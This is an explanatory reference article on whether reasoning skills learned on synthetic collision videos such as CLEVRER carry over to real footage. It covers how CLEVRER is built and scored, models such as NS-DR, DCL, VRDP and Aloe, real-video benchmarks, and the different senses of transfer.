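# Synthetic and real video reasoning benchmarks: does skill learned on CLEVRER-style scenes transfer to real footage?

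## CLEVRER, real-video benchmarks and what transfer means

Video reasoning benchmarks are sets of short videos with questions that test whether a computer model can work out what happened in a scene, why it happened and what will happen next. Some contain synthetic video, which a program renders from a simulation, so the exact position of every object is known. Others contain real footage, recorded by a camera, of anything from balls on a table to somebody tidying a bedroom. In *CLEVRER* (2019), Yi, Gan and colleagues introduced a widely used synthetic set of 20,000 clips in which simple solids slide over a plain surface and collide. Does a model that has learned to reason about such clips reason as well about real ones?

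Skill learned in simulation may not transfer to real footage, because the features that make a simulation a good test also make it less like real footage. A simulator stores the answers to questions that no annotator could settle by eye. *SYNCR* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation because time offsets, 3D distances and speeds are hard to annotate at scale on real footage. Its questions span several clips, some of them from CLEVRER. A designer who controls the scene can also balance the answers, so that the wording of a question gives little away. When told to guess without seeing the videos, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 22.3% on *SYNCR*, slightly below the 24.4% expected by chance.

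Real-video questions are far easier to answer without the video. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro only the questions and answer options from Video-MME, a general-purpose benchmark. It chose correctly 58.2% of the time, against 25% by chance. If it guessed evenly among four options whenever it couldn't work out the answer, it worked out about 44% of the answers without the video. Simulated benchmarks can have the same problem. After training on SYNCR's examples, one model scored 39.5% on route-planning questions with no video, where chance is 25%.

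CLEVRER's tight control limits it to a very narrow range of scenes. TechTalks' *How to teach AI to reason about videos* (2020) warned soon after CLEVRER appeared that a high score on it need not mean a model can handle messy real scenes. Chuang Gan, one of CLEVRER's creators, acknowledged in the article that NS-DR, the model released alongside the dataset, had several limitations in rich visual environments. Gan also worked on STAR, a benchmark of real household video. In the *STAR* paper (2024), Wu, Yu and colleagues still called it unclear how far success on synthetic datasets extends to real situations.

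### How CLEVRER works

Each CLEVRER video lasts five seconds. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, made of rubber or metal, in one of eight colours, which gives 48 possible combinations. A physics engine computes how the objects move, and a renderer turns the result into frames. The engine also simulates the two seconds after the clip ends. The model isn't given this part, which determines the answers to questions about the future.

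The dataset has about 300,000 questions of four types. Descriptive questions are about what the clip shows, such as the material of the last object to hit the cyan cylinder. Explanatory questions are about what was responsible for an event, such as a collision between the rubber cylinder and the metal cylinder. Predictive questions are about what will happen next, and counterfactual questions are about what would happen without a particular object, such as the cyan cylinder. Descriptive questions take a short answer. For the other three types, the model has to judge each answer in a list as true or false.

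CLEVRER's questions are generated from templates, and each has a functional program, which is the same question written as a sequence of operations that a computer can run on a description of the scene. Running the program produces the answer label, so nobody has to watch the video. A copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, includes the program for a question about which event will happen if the cyan sphere is removed. The program starts with the list of objects, keeps the cyan ones, keeps the spheres among those, and checks that exactly one object remains. It then fetches the events that occur without that object and tests whether the proposed answer is among them.

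Explanatory questions also require information about causes, which a list of trajectories doesn't contain. CLEVRER represents a video's events as a causal graph, with arrows from earlier events to later ones. Event A is responsible for event B if a path of arrows leads from A to B. Suppose a red sphere enters and hits a cyan cylinder, which then hits a metal cylinder. The red sphere's entrance is responsible for the second collision, even though the sphere never touches the metal cylinder.

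Only three kinds of event can be connected in this way: an object enters, an object leaves, or two objects collide. In *CLEVRER-Humans*, Mao, Yang and colleagues restate the rule as a heuristic (A comes before B and the two share at least one object) and note that people do not always agree with it. For example, it counts a metal sphere as the cause of a rubber sphere's exit even when the rubber sphere would have rolled out of view anyway. The label is exact in that it follows from the rule without error, but the rule may not capture what people mean by a cause.

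### Two ways to count a correct answer

CLEVRER's multiple-choice questions are scored in two ways, and the results can differ widely. Per-option accuracy scores each option as a separate true-or-false judgement. Per-question accuracy gives credit only when the model judges all of a question's options correctly.

One counterfactual question in the Hugging Face copy is about what will happen without the green sphere. It lists four possible collisions, two marked correct and two marked wrong. A model that judges three of the four correctly scores 75% per option but gets no per-question credit, which requires all four to be right. Random answers to CLEVRER's counterfactual questions score 50.1% per option but only 10.3% per question. Guessing gets every option right one time in sixteen (6.25%) with four options and one time in eight (12.5%) with three, so a mix of the two falls in between. A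 model that is right on 75% of options, with its errors scattered at random, would get every option right on about 32% of four-option questions.

Comparing scores across papers can also mislead, because the same Hugging Face entry includes a second version of the question. This version is rewritten as a prompt for a chat model and asks for the single best of four options, answered with one letter. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so a score of 30% would be close to chance. Under CLEVRER's original per-question rule, the same score would be about three times chance.

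### What changes when a camera does the recording

CLEVRER differs from real footage partly because it covers so little physics, which is not a limit of simulation itself. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues, 2023) compares sixteen benchmarks, nearly all of them simulated, by the physics they involve. It lists collision as CLEVRER's only physical concept and classes its scenes as "3D simplistic". Other synthetic benchmarks in the survey include objects that hide or contain one another, and one, Physion, includes draping. CLEVRER also lacks properties that show only when objects interact, such as a mass or electric charge that can't be judged from an object's appearance. Real objects can have such properties, as when a closed milk carton looks the same full or empty but differs in mass.

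The most obvious change is in appearance. CLEVRER has 48 possible objects on a clean floor, while a household video has clutter, bad light and much more varied objects. People recorded the videos behind STAR with personal phones or cameras in all sorts of rooms, and Wu and colleagues describe the results as noisy and limited in quality. Occlusion is also worse, because a hand usually covers the object it is moving. When the camera moves, everything in the frame shifts, and a model must separate the camera's motion from the object's before it can estimate a speed or predict a collision. Clothes, food and bedding change shape as well as place, so position and velocity are not enough to describe their state.

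People are harder than any of these for a model that reasons through physics because, unlike cubes, they act on plans. STAR's prediction questions show the first quarter of an action and ask what the person will do next, and the laws of motion don't determine whether someone who reaches towards a table will pick up the book or the cup. Human habit also reintroduces shortcuts. Wu and colleagues note that some verb-object pairs, such as "wear clothes", occur so often that a model could answer without seeing the scene, so they kept only verbs and nouns that appear in more than one combination in their data.

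Finally, labels on real video are less certain. Wu and colleagues showed each of their generated questions to three crowd workers, whose choices matched the generated answers for between 78.5% and 85.3% of questions, depending on the type. They kept only the items that passed this check and another for ill-posed questions, so the published set is cleaner than those figures suggest, but CLEVRER avoids the problem of deciding what the video shows. Labels on real video are also sparser. As *Look, Remember and Reason* (2023) points out, STAR has no continuous object tracks, only scene graphs (descriptions of a scene as people and objects, with the relations between them) for selected frames. A motion model that learned from an object's position in every frame of CLEVRER therefore has no equivalent labels to learn from in STAR.

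### The main kinds of real-video benchmark

Real-video benchmarks differ in how many of these difficulties they include. The closest to CLEVRER use footage of simple physical events. Real-Billiard, for example, contains recordings of actual three-cushion billiards games, which closely resemble CLEVRER's scenes of rigid objects colliding on a plane. *Dynamic Visual Reasoning by Learning Differentiable Physics Models from Video and Language* (2021) added six generated questions per video, such as whether one ball will hit another. *PhysicsMind* (2026) tests mechanics on matching real and simulated set-ups, so the physics stays the same while the source of the images changes. Other benchmarks ask about physical cause and effect in more varied real scenes. *PhysVista* (2026) places CausalVQA and CoPhyBench in this group because both ask about outcomes or the effect of an intervention.

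Daily-activity benchmarks focus on people. Among them, STAR, which has about 60,000 questions on clips from ordinary homes, is the most relevant comparison with CLEVRER. It also attaches a functional program to every question, so researchers can reuse CLEVRER's style of model as well as its style of question.

General video benchmarks such as Video-MME mix perception, reasoning and knowledge across many subjects. Developers often report them for video-language models, the large pretrained models that take in frames and text and answer in text. Scores on these benchmarks are also the easiest to misread. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 115 video benchmarks of many kinds and found 35 on which some method that uses no frames came within five percentage points of a strong model given the full video. In some of those cases the strong model was itself near chance, so the benchmark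 may be too hard rather than answerable without the video. On the 51 benchmarks where the audit tested frame order, models given the frames in shuffled order kept a median 96% of their accuracy. Shuffling removes most of the information about motion, so if training on synthetic physics fails to raise a score on such a benchmark, the reason may be that the benchmark barely tests motion.

One remedy is to pair each question with two nearly identical videos that have different correct answers, so that a guess from the text alone cannot be right for both. Minimal Video Pairs, which *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes, does this. However, it mixes real and simulated scenes, so its overall score doesn't measure performance on real footage alone.

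### Design transfer, skill transfer and score agreement

"CLEVRER transfers to real video" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is routinely taken as evidence for another.

Design transfer means that an architecture developed on synthetic video also works after researchers retrain it on real footage. The learned weights may change completely, but the overall design stays the same. A neuro-symbolic model, for instance, still uses neural networks to turn the video and the question into symbols, and explicit rules to compute the answer. To test design transfer, researchers train the architecture on real videos and compare it with other architectures trained on the same data, because a good score alone could be due to the data rather than the design. If the architecture works only when somebody supplies object tracks, it has transferred only to annotated footage.

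Skill transfer means that training a model on synthetic video raises its accuracy on real footage it did not train on. To test for it, researchers measure a pretrained model's accuracy on questions about real video, fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller, targeted dataset) with synthetic examples only, and measure it again on the same real-video questions. As a control, Ghazanfari and colleagues trained one copy of their model on the same synthetic videos and questions but with random wrong answers, to see whether exposure to the format alone would raise its accuracy.

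Score agreement, which involves no training, means that models that do better on a synthetic benchmark also do better on a real one. Researchers can test for it by running many models on both and computing a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings match exactly and near 0 if they are unrelated. Ghazanfari and colleagues compared 17 models this way and rightly cautioned that general video ability could raise a model's scores on both benchmarks without any shared skill in the reasoning that the synthetic one targets.

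One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. A neuro-symbolic design may retrain well on household video even if nothing it learned from CLEVRER helps there. Two benchmarks may rank models alike because larger models are better at nearly everything, even if fine-tuning on the synthetic benchmark doesn't improve performance on real footage. And a model may learn a useful skill from simulated clips even if those clips are a poor test for comparing models.

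For skill transfer one would like to know how much of the improvement survives the move, as well as whether any does. A simple ratio gives a first answer:

share of gain retained = (real accuracy after training − real accuracy before) ÷ (synthetic accuracy after training − synthetic accuracy before)

Both gains are in percentage points, and the synthetic gain must be measured on videos outside the training set. The ratio is this reference's own calculation from published accuracies. For example, one SYNCR task is to put four shuffled segments of a video in order. Synthetic training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight video-language model, from 55.0% to 98.0% on held-out CLEVRER clips, a gain of 43 points. On the same task with real footage, the model gained 9 points on Assembly101, a set of assembly recordings, and 19 on Panoptic, which shows people in a multi-camera studio.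 The model therefore retained 21% and 44% of its synthetic gain, respectively.

At 98%, the synthetic score has almost no room left to rise, which can hold down the ratio's denominator and make transfer look stronger than it is. The ratio is even less reliable when the synthetic gain is small. The same training added only 4 points on SYNCR's object-counting questions, so a two-point rise on real footage would give a ratio of plus 50%, and a two-point fall would give minus 50%. Changes of that size are well within sampling error for a few hundred questions.

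## How models solve synthetic collision videos

NS-DR (Neuro-Symbolic Dynamic Reasoning), the model that Yi and colleagues released with CLEVRER, has four parts. One describes the objects in each frame, one predicts how they move, one translates the question into a program, and one runs the program. Later models improved individual parts of this design or abandoned it. Each part of NS-DR relies on different features of CLEVRER's simple scenes, so each may fail for a different reason on real footage.

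### One counterfactual question, step by step

One question in the CLEVRER paper is about what would happen without the rubber sphere. One proposed answer is that the cube will collide with the metal sphere, and NS-DR has to classify that answer as true or false.

The first component of NS-DR, the frame parser, is a Mask R-CNN, a widely used neural network that finds and outlines objects in images. It processes one frame at a time and outputs a mask (the pixels the object covers), a colour, a material, a shape and a confidence score for each object. Yi and colleagues trained it on 4,000 frames, for which the simulator supplied the correct masks and attributes. NS-DR keeps only detections with a confidence score above 0.9 and checks that their attributes match from frame to frame.

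The motion predictor, PropNet (short for Propagation Network), receives these objects and outputs their movements and collisions. It treats the scene as a graph, with a node for each object and links between objects. A node stores the object's position and appearance over a short stretch of recent time, and a link stores whether the two objects are colliding. To work out the next time step, PropNet passes messages along the links. In simplified form:

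message from B to A = f(link between A and B, state of A, state of B)

new state of A = g(position and appearance of A, sum of messages to A, old state of A)

Both f and g are neural networks that learn from observed motion. NS-DR runs two rounds of messages per time step, so a push can travel through one object to another. PropNet then repeats the process from its own prediction. NS-DR removes the rubber sphere by deleting its node and links, then runs the prediction again to produce a list of the collisions predicted without the sphere.

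The question parser is a sequence-to-sequence network that takes only text as input and turns the question into a functional program. Yi and colleagues trained it on 1,000 questions paired with their programs and found that more examples brought no real gain. A second network turns the answer options into programs. In this example, the question's program finds the rubber sphere and fetches the events that would happen without it. The option's program picks out one event, a collision between the cube and the metal sphere.

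The last component, the program executor, is a set of Python functions with no learned parameters. For each option, it runs the option's program and then the question's program, and outputs "yes" if the proposed collision is on PropNet's list.

Yi and colleagues call NS-DR an "oracle model", presumably because its training depends on simulator labels. At test time, however, it receives only the video and the question.

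### Where NS-DR gained, and why

The table gives the accuracies that each model's developers reported for CLEVRER, in percent. All but the descriptive scores are per question.

| Model | Year | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | – | 29.2 | 8.1 | 25.5 | 10.3 |
| MAC (V+) | 2019 | 86.4 | 22.3 | 42.9 | 25.1 |
| NS-DR | 2019 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 42.2 |
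| DCL | 2021 | 90.7 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 46.5 |
| Aloe | 2020 | 94.0 | 96.0 | 87.5 | 75.6 |
| VRDP (best version) | 2021 | 93.4 | 91.9 | 91.4 | 84.3 |

MAC (V+), among the strongest of the first baselines, is an end-to-end neural model that attends to different parts of the video as it processes the question. It also receives object masks and attributes from a parser. Without them, its accuracy drops from 42.9% to 16.5% on predictive questions and from 25.1% to 13.7% on counterfactual ones. NS-DR leads MAC (V+) by less than two points on descriptive questions, so object recognition does not account for the difference between the two models.

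The largest gap, 57 points, is on explanatory questions, which need no simulation because everything they ask about happens in the clip. NS-DR's executor contains a function that returns all the causal ancestors of an event, and CLEVRER's labels follow the same definition of a cause. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from a rule that Yi and colleagues wrote into the model. *Deterministic Event-Graph Substrates as World Models for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026) is consistent with this. It applies fixed rules to a log of a video's events and correctly answers 99.86% of explanatory questions, but only 69.50% of predictive and 59.85% of counterfactual ones. Once the events are known, explanatory questions only require applying CLEVRER's definition of a cause, whereas predictive and counterfactual questions require using physics to work out events that aren't in the clip.

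PropNet is NS-DR's weak point. A small error in an object's path can turn a collision into a near miss, which changes the collisions that would have followed. Yi and colleagues blamed the low counterfactual score on such long-range prediction. They also tested a version in which PropNet predicts only paths and the system infers collisions from sudden changes in velocity. Predictive accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.1%, while counterfactual accuracy hardly changed, at 42.0%.

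### DCL: learning concepts from answers

NS-DR's other weakness is that it needs labels that a simulator generates automatically but people would have to add by hand to real footage. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) eliminated the need for most of these labels in *Grounding Physical Concepts of Objects and Events Through Dynamic Visual Reasoning*. Their model, DCL (Dynamic Concept Learner), learns what "cube" or "collide" means from question-answer pairs alone.

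DCL represents each concept as a vector, a list of numbers that training can adjust. To decide whether an object is a cube, it compares the object's visual features with the vector for "cube":

score = (similarity to "cube" − 0.15) ÷ 0.2

The executor uses these graded scores instead of firm labels, so training can propagate the error from a wrong answer back through the program and correct the concept vectors. If the answer to "What colour is the cube?" is "blue", the vectors for "cube" and "blue" both become a little more accurate.

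DCL also detects collisions without labels. It still uses PropNet to predict motion, but it pastes the predicted image of each object into its predicted position and looks for collisions in the resulting scene as it does in the original clip. It needs less supervision than NS-DR, but it does start from a pretrained object detector and learn to parse questions from the same 1,000 programs.

DCL does almost as well without the simulator's attribute and collision labels. When Chen and colleagues supplied them, its counterfactual score rose only from 46.5% to 46.9%. DCL also recognised colour, shape and material with more than 99% accuracy, and collisions with 96.9%. Since it still answered fewer than half of the counterfactual questions correctly, it must be failing mainly at predicting motion.

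### VRDP: fitting a physics engine to each clip

*Dynamic Visual Reasoning by Learning Differentiable Physics Models from Video and Language* presents VRDP (Visual Reasoning with Differentiable Physics), which replaces PropNet with a physics engine based on the laws of motion. The engine has friction and collisions built in and needs only the values for the particular clip, such as each object's starting velocity and mass. VRDP finds these values by simulating the clip, measuring how far the simulated paths are from the observed ones, and adjusting the values until the difference is small. The engine is differentiable, meaning VRDP can calculate how a small change in any value would alter the simulated paths.

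When two objects collide, the engine changes the first one's speed along the line of contact by

(1 + r₁r₂) × m₂ ÷ (m₁ + m₂) × closing speed

where m is an object's mass and r its restitution, or bounciness. A heavy second object changes the first one's motion more than a light one does. For counterfactual questions, VRDP deletes the object and runs the fitted engine again.

Even with correct physics, VRDP's accuracy depended on how it fitted its values to the video. When it fitted all values to all frames at once, it scored 49.6% on counterfactual questions, barely better than DCL. The score rose to 74.1% when it first used the frames before any collision to estimate each object's starting position and velocity, and only then estimated mass and bounciness. Extending the fit gradually from the first 40 frames to the full clip raised the score to 84.3%. Predictive questions gained most from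 a final adjustment to the last 20 frames, which raised accuracy from 76.5% to 91.4%, because a forecast depends on where objects are when the clip ends.

The 84.3% score is for a version that used attribute labels and hand-written rules. With an object detector but no attribute labels, VRDP scored 91.5% on descriptive, 85.2% on explanatory, 89.2% on predictive and 80.7% on counterfactual questions. When an unsupervised method found the objects, the counterfactual score was 75.7%.

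### Aloe and the claim that symbols are needed

Yi and colleagues listed understanding the "symbolic logic behind the questions" as one of three essentials for CLEVRER, and the weak results of the end-to-end baselines seemed to support using an explicit program. Ding, Hill and colleagues (2020) then introduced a model without an explicit program that beat NS-DR and DCL on all four question types (*Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning*).

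The model Aloe uses a network called MONet, which learns without labels, to divide each frame into eight slots and describe the contents of each slot with a vector. Aloe samples 25 frames, which gives 200 vectors, and feeds them into a transformer along with the words of the question and the answer option. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, every item can draw on information from every other. The transformer outputs the probability that the option is correct. Aloe has no list of attributes, no physics engine and no question parser.

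Aloe's transformer has to learn which slots hold the same object across frames, because MONet may put a cube in the second slot in one frame and the fifth in the next. Ding and colleagues also trained the transformer to reconstruct object vectors they had hidden, a task that rewards learning how objects move. Without this task, the counterfactual score fell from 75.6% to 68.7%.

Other changes to Aloe reduced its accuracy far more. Replacing the object slots with features from a plain grid over the image cut counterfactual accuracy to 32.4%. Letting objects interact only within a frame, and passing information between frames only as whole frames, cut it to 55.1%. So a model can do without an explicit program on CLEVRER, but Aloe still depended heavily on dividing the video into objects.

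VRDP later overtook Aloe on predictive and counterfactual questions, while Aloe stayed ahead on explanatory ones. The comparison isn't quite even, since VRDP's best version used labels that Aloe didn't use. With unsupervised object detection, VRDP's counterfactual score is almost identical to Aloe's. The clearer advantage of built-in physics is that it requires less training data. VRDP needed 20% of CLEVRER's training data to do about as well as the competing models did with 80%, whereas Aloe's counterfactual accuracy fell to 37% when only half the training data had answers. This matters for real footage because people have to spend time producing each answer.

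Ding and colleagues made a different argument, that symbolic modules are brittle. Moving NS-DR to CATER, a synthetic benchmark about tracking hidden objects, would require replacing NS-DR's collision logic with occlusion rules and changing the frame parser to match. Aloe moved to CATER without changes to its architecture.

According to the Aloe paper's appendix, roughly 71% of CLEVRER's counterfactual questions can be answered correctly without working out an altered course of events. In about 47% of the questions, the removed object never hit anything, so removing it changes nothing. A program that ignored the removal and reported what happened in the clip could answer about 45% of the rest. Aloe scored 59.8% on the remaining, harder questions, which is well above chance, but its overall counterfactual score of 75.6% probably overstates its ability to reason about counterfactuals.

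### CLEVRER results in 2025 and 2026

The scores above are now mostly of historical interest, though VRDP and Aloe long remained the reference points. In November 2025, *SRNN* (2025) still named VRDP the best neuro-symbolic model on CLEVRER and Aloe the best end-to-end model. Other models had scored higher on particular question types. The survey by Melnik and colleagues lists a predictive score of 93%, and *Think before You Simulate* (2025), which uses a logic program to direct a neural simulator, reports state-of-the-art results on all four types.

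Newer CLEVRER scores are harder to compare with older ones. According to *Causal-JEPA* (2026), the server that graded test-set answers is unavailable, so researchers have to use the validation set, whose answers are public. The purpose of testing has also changed. *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (2025) uses CLEVRER to diagnose general-purpose models. It uses descriptive and explanatory questions to test perception, predictive questions to test physics, and counterfactual questions as the main measure.

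General-purpose models still struggle with the counterfactual questions, and the best recent approach is similar to NS-DR's original plan. *PhysMind* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) combines pretrained tools that segment objects, reconstruct their shapes and track them in three dimensions. It then fits equations of motion to the tracks, much as VRDP does. A video-language model selects tests to run in the reconstructed scene, such as removing an object and checking for contacts. A follow-up, *Asking the World* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), lets the model revise the reconstruction when the simulation doesn't match the video. Neither system was trained on CLEVRER.

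The next table gives per-question accuracy on the same 1,000 validation videos, without descriptive questions.

| System | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no video | 27.0 | 24.7 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.3 | 42.7 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.2 | 85.7 | 51.3 |
| PhysMind | 77.0 | 67.0 | 70.6 |
| Asking the World | 83.9 | 88.6 | 75.2 |

GPT-5.5's predictive score is rather impressive given that the model received only eight still frames per video. GPT-5.5 is also older than the GPT-6 Astra model tested on SYNCR, so the table does not show an upper limit for general-purpose models. Both reconstruction systems run on Gemini 3 Flash, so the jump from 16.6% to 75.2% comes from the parts of the system around the model. VRDP scored higher in 2021, at 84.3%, but it was trained on CLEVRER and tested on a different set of questions.

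The wording of CLEVRER's explanatory questions reveals more about the answers than the benchmark's reputation suggests. Without the video, Gemini 3 Flash answered 27.0% of them correctly (first row), while random answers would score about 7%. MAC (V+) scored lower in 2019 with the video. On predictive and counterfactual questions, Gemini 3 Flash without the video scored at chance.

Both teams also tested their systems with parts removed. When Yang and colleagues gave the answering model the reconstructed paths but no way to rerun the scene, counterfactual accuracy on 100 videos fell from 71.9% to 16.2%, while predictive accuracy stayed about the same. Zeng and colleagues found a similar contrast. Counterfactual accuracy was 9.7% with detailed object tracks alone and 70.8% with a single simulation built from them. In PhysMind, 92% of the errors arose while the system was reconstructing the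 scene, for instance from merged masks or mistimed collisions. Success on real footage therefore depends mostly on perception and motion fitting.

Small models can also do well after training on CLEVRER. In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026), a video-language model fine-tuned to answer directly got 90.6% of items right. Training it to write out mixed styles of reasoning before answering gave 73.9%. Most items were single answer options, so these scores can't be compared with the per-question scores in the tables.

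### What CLEVRER guarantees to each part

The frame parser always has a correct label to choose because the objects' attributes come from a closed list, which would have no correct label for a striped mug. No two objects in a clip have the same combination of attributes, so a red metal cube that appears in two frames must be the same cube. NS-DR uses this to discard inconsistent detections, and DCL uses it to repair tracks when objects pass close to each other. Neither method would work for two white cups on a kitchen table. At most six objects are visible at once, so *Causal-JEPA* needs only seven slots, including one for the background.

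Predicting motion depends on more assumptions than the other steps. CLEVRER's objects are rigid, equal in size and confined to a flat table. Yi and colleagues chose equal sizes so that nothing would bounce upwards in a collision, and they threw out simulations in which the same two objects collided twice. VRDP builds several of these regularities into its method. It learns one radius and one set of resistance values from ten videos and applies them to all the others. It also converts image positions into table positions, using a camera calibration estimated from 20 videos. Neither step suits hand-held phone footage of a folded towel, because the camera moves and the towel has no single radius.

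Some information is missing even under these conditions. If an object hits nothing, its mass and bounciness can't be inferred, so VRDP uses default values. If a collision happens right after an object enters, there are too few frames to estimate the object's starting velocity. PhysMind's equations cover free flight and straight-line sliding with constant friction, so they suit CLEVRER but can't describe the motion of a cup in someone's hand.

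CLEVRER's questions follow so few templates that the question parser can learn to map sentences to programs from 1,000 examples. But people phrase the same question in many ways, and they ask about things for which the programs have no operation.

That last problem comes from the executor. Its functions cover only CLEVRER's three kinds of event and one kind of hypothetical, the removal of an object. Answering a question about what would happen if someone opened the fridge would require new functions, new event labels and a motion predictor that can simulate the result. The executor also assumes that a phrase like "the rubber sphere" refers to exactly one object, which is always true in CLEVRER but often not in ordinary speech.

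Aloe does not use the attribute list, the templates or the hand-written functions. It still needs MONet to separate the objects, and MONet learned to do this from CLEVRER's uncluttered frames. Ding and colleagues acknowledged that they had applied Aloe only to synthetic data, and said this was mainly because of a lack of real-world datasets that test this kind of reasoning.

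## Testing collision and motion models on filmed objects

Unlike Aloe, VRDP and DCL each test their models on a small set of real videos. Both use footage with much of CLEVRER's simplicity, such as a few rigid objects in plain colours, so that clutter or unpredictable people could not explain a failure. Both train on some of the real videos and test on others, so their results are evidence of design transfer. Skill transfer is a stricter test, because everything the model knows about the task has to come from simulation.

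### Billiard balls

Real-Billiard's three-cushion games differ physically from CLEVRER's scenes mainly because the table has cushions, while CLEVRER's floor has no walls. Billiards involves only spheres, which helps VRDP because VRDP's physics engine has trouble fitting scenes with many collisions between cubes.

Real-Billiard has 62 training videos and only five test videos. According to the supplement to the VRDP paper, a general-purpose detector fine-tuned on 30 billiard images located the balls, and people then removed its wrong detections by hand. VRDP probably worked from cleaner tracks than a detector alone would supply, so the experiment mainly tests motion prediction.

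*Dynamic Visual Reasoning by Learning Differentiable Physics Models from Video and Language* compares VRDP with five neural networks that learn motion from examples and have no laws of physics built in. The table gives each model's prediction error (multiplied by 1,000) over the first 20 time steps, which training covered, and over the next 20. It also gives each model's accuracy on the generated questions.

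| Model | Error, steps 1–20 | Error, steps 21–40 | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRDP | 0.24 | 0.88 | 80.6 |
| CIN | 0.30 | 2.34 | 72.2 |
| IN | 0.37 | 2.72 | 69.4 |
| OM | 0.59 | 3.23 | 61.1 |
| VIN | 1.02 | 5.11 | 58.3 |
| CVP | 3.57 | 6.63 | 58.3 |

Over the first 20 steps, VRDP is only slightly more accurate than CIN, the best of the networks. Over the next 20, CIN's error grows almost eightfold and VRDP's less than fourfold, which leaves VRDP's error 62% lower. Built-in physics should widen the gap in this way, because the law that slows a rolling ball is the same at step 40 as at step 20, whereas the networks were not trained to predict that far ahead.

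The question-answering result is much weaker evidence. The published examples are all true-or-false questions, such as whether the red ball will hit the top side of the table, so guessing would score about 50%. Every accuracy in the table matches a whole number of correct answers out of 36, which suggests that VRDP got 29 right and CIN 26. Six questions for each of five videos would make 30, so the exact count is unclear, but the test is tiny either way. A lead of three answers could easily be luck. The comparison also leaves out end-to-end models such as Aloe and MAC, so it doesn't test whether a neuro-symbolic model answers questions about real billiards better than they do.

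### Block towers

Three years before CLEVRER, Adam Lerer, Sam Gross and Rob Fergus tested whether skill learned in simulation transfers to real objects. In *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example* (2016), they trained neural networks on simulated towers of wooden blocks, then tested whether the networks could predict if real towers would fall. The networks did about as well as people.

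Chen and colleagues reused 493 of the real tower videos and generated CLEVRER-style questions for them. They trained DCL on 393 of the videos and tested it on the other 100. Because the training videos were real, this is a test of design transfer. DCL had to learn "falling", a concept that CLEVRER doesn't contain, from the questions and answers alone.

DCL averaged 92.6%, against 87.7% for MAC (V), the version of MAC without object labels. The two models tied on existence questions, such as whether any red block is falling. DCL's largest lead was on counting questions, at 84.1% against 75.0%. Chen and colleagues attribute this lead to DCL estimating the probability that each block is falling and adding these up, whereas MAC chooses a number directly, without representing the state of individual blocks. DCL also classified blocks as falling or not with 91.8% accuracy.

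None of these questions required a prediction or a counterfactual, so they did not test DCL's motion predictor, its weakest component on CLEVRER. In Real-Billiard, motion prediction was the hard part, and hand-cleaned detections made perception easy. Neither test evaluates a whole model on real footage, from finding the objects to predicting what they will do.

### Hidden mass and magnetism

*Compositional Physical Reasoning of Objects and Events from Videos* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) tests all these steps together on harder physics. Its benchmark, ComPhy, gives a model one target video and several short reference videos of the same objects. One object may be five times as heavy as another, or carry an electric charge that repels another, without looking any different. The model must infer these properties from how the objects move and use them to answer questions about the target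 video, such as what would happen if a sphere were lighter. The team's own model, PCR (Physical Concept Reasoner), is structured much like DCL but adds a network that infers mass and charge from the objects' paths.

For the real version, the team filmed 492 slow-motion videos with an iPhone, using magnets in place of electric charge. They also cut out the filmed objects and placed them on nine different backgrounds, so the footage is not exactly what the camera recorded. The videos form 123 sets, each with one target and three reference videos. The team fine-tuned the trainable models on 60 sets and reported scores on 20 others. This again tests design transfer, since the models were trained on real examples. The team reported no score for a model trained on the synthetic videos alone.

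The next table gives accuracy in percent, per question for the predictive and counterfactual types. The question-only network never receives the video.

| Model | Factual, synthetic | Factual, real | Predictive, synthetic | Predictive, real | Counterfactual, synthetic | Counterfactual, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 29.7 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 25.0 | 9.1 | 20.8 |
| Question-only network | 39.0 | 50.6 | 28.7 | 46.0 | 12.5 | 32.2 |
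| MAC | 68.6 | 58.9 | 32.2 | 57.1 | 16.0 | 35.8 |
| Aloe | 54.3 | 60.8 | 35.2 | 42.4 | 20.8 | 28.7 |
| PCR | 76.0 | 63.5 | 62.0 | 62.7 | 29.0 | 36.5 |
| People | 90.6 | 90.0 | 75.9 | 90.0 | 52.9 | 88.9 |

PCR's lead over the question-only network shrinks on real footage, from 37 points to 13 on factual questions, from 33 to 17 on predictive ones and from 16.5 to 4.3 on counterfactual ones. PCR itself seems to lose little, and its counterfactual score rises, but the question-only network improves far more. The answers in the real set are probably less well balanced, since always giving the most common training answer for a question type scores 41.7% on the real factual questions, compared with 30.9% on the synthetic ones.

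PCR beats every other model on all three types of questions about real videos, but the margins are narrow and the test is small. The real dataset has 134 counterfactual questions. If they are spread evenly across the sets, the 20 sets used for scoring contain about 22 of them, and PCR's lead over the question-only network is one question.

Aloe beat both MAC and the question-only network on predictive and counterfactual questions about synthetic videos, but it did worse than the question-only network when the videos were real. Sixty sets of real videos were probably too few for Aloe, which had also needed a lot of training data on CLEVRER.

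The synthetic version also assumes that an object's charge stays the same in every video of a set. Magnets break this assumption because they have two poles, so the same object can attract another in one video and repel it in the next. PCR combines what it infers from the separate reference videos into one description of the objects, which is risky if a property can change between videos. Real interactions are also more complicated, and some lift objects off the table. Inferring hidden properties was already hard in simulation, where PCR identified colours with 96.3% accuracy but charge with only 68.1%.

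Real footage may be only part of the difficulty. ComPhy-DIV, a second synthetic version, adds objects such as mugs and chairs and uses nine textured backgrounds. PCR's predictive accuracy on it was 34.9%, 10 points above the question-only network, compared with a lead of 17 points on the real videos. People scored 73.7%, almost as high as on the original synthetic set. So more varied objects and backgrounds can remove most of PCR's advantage even in rendered video.

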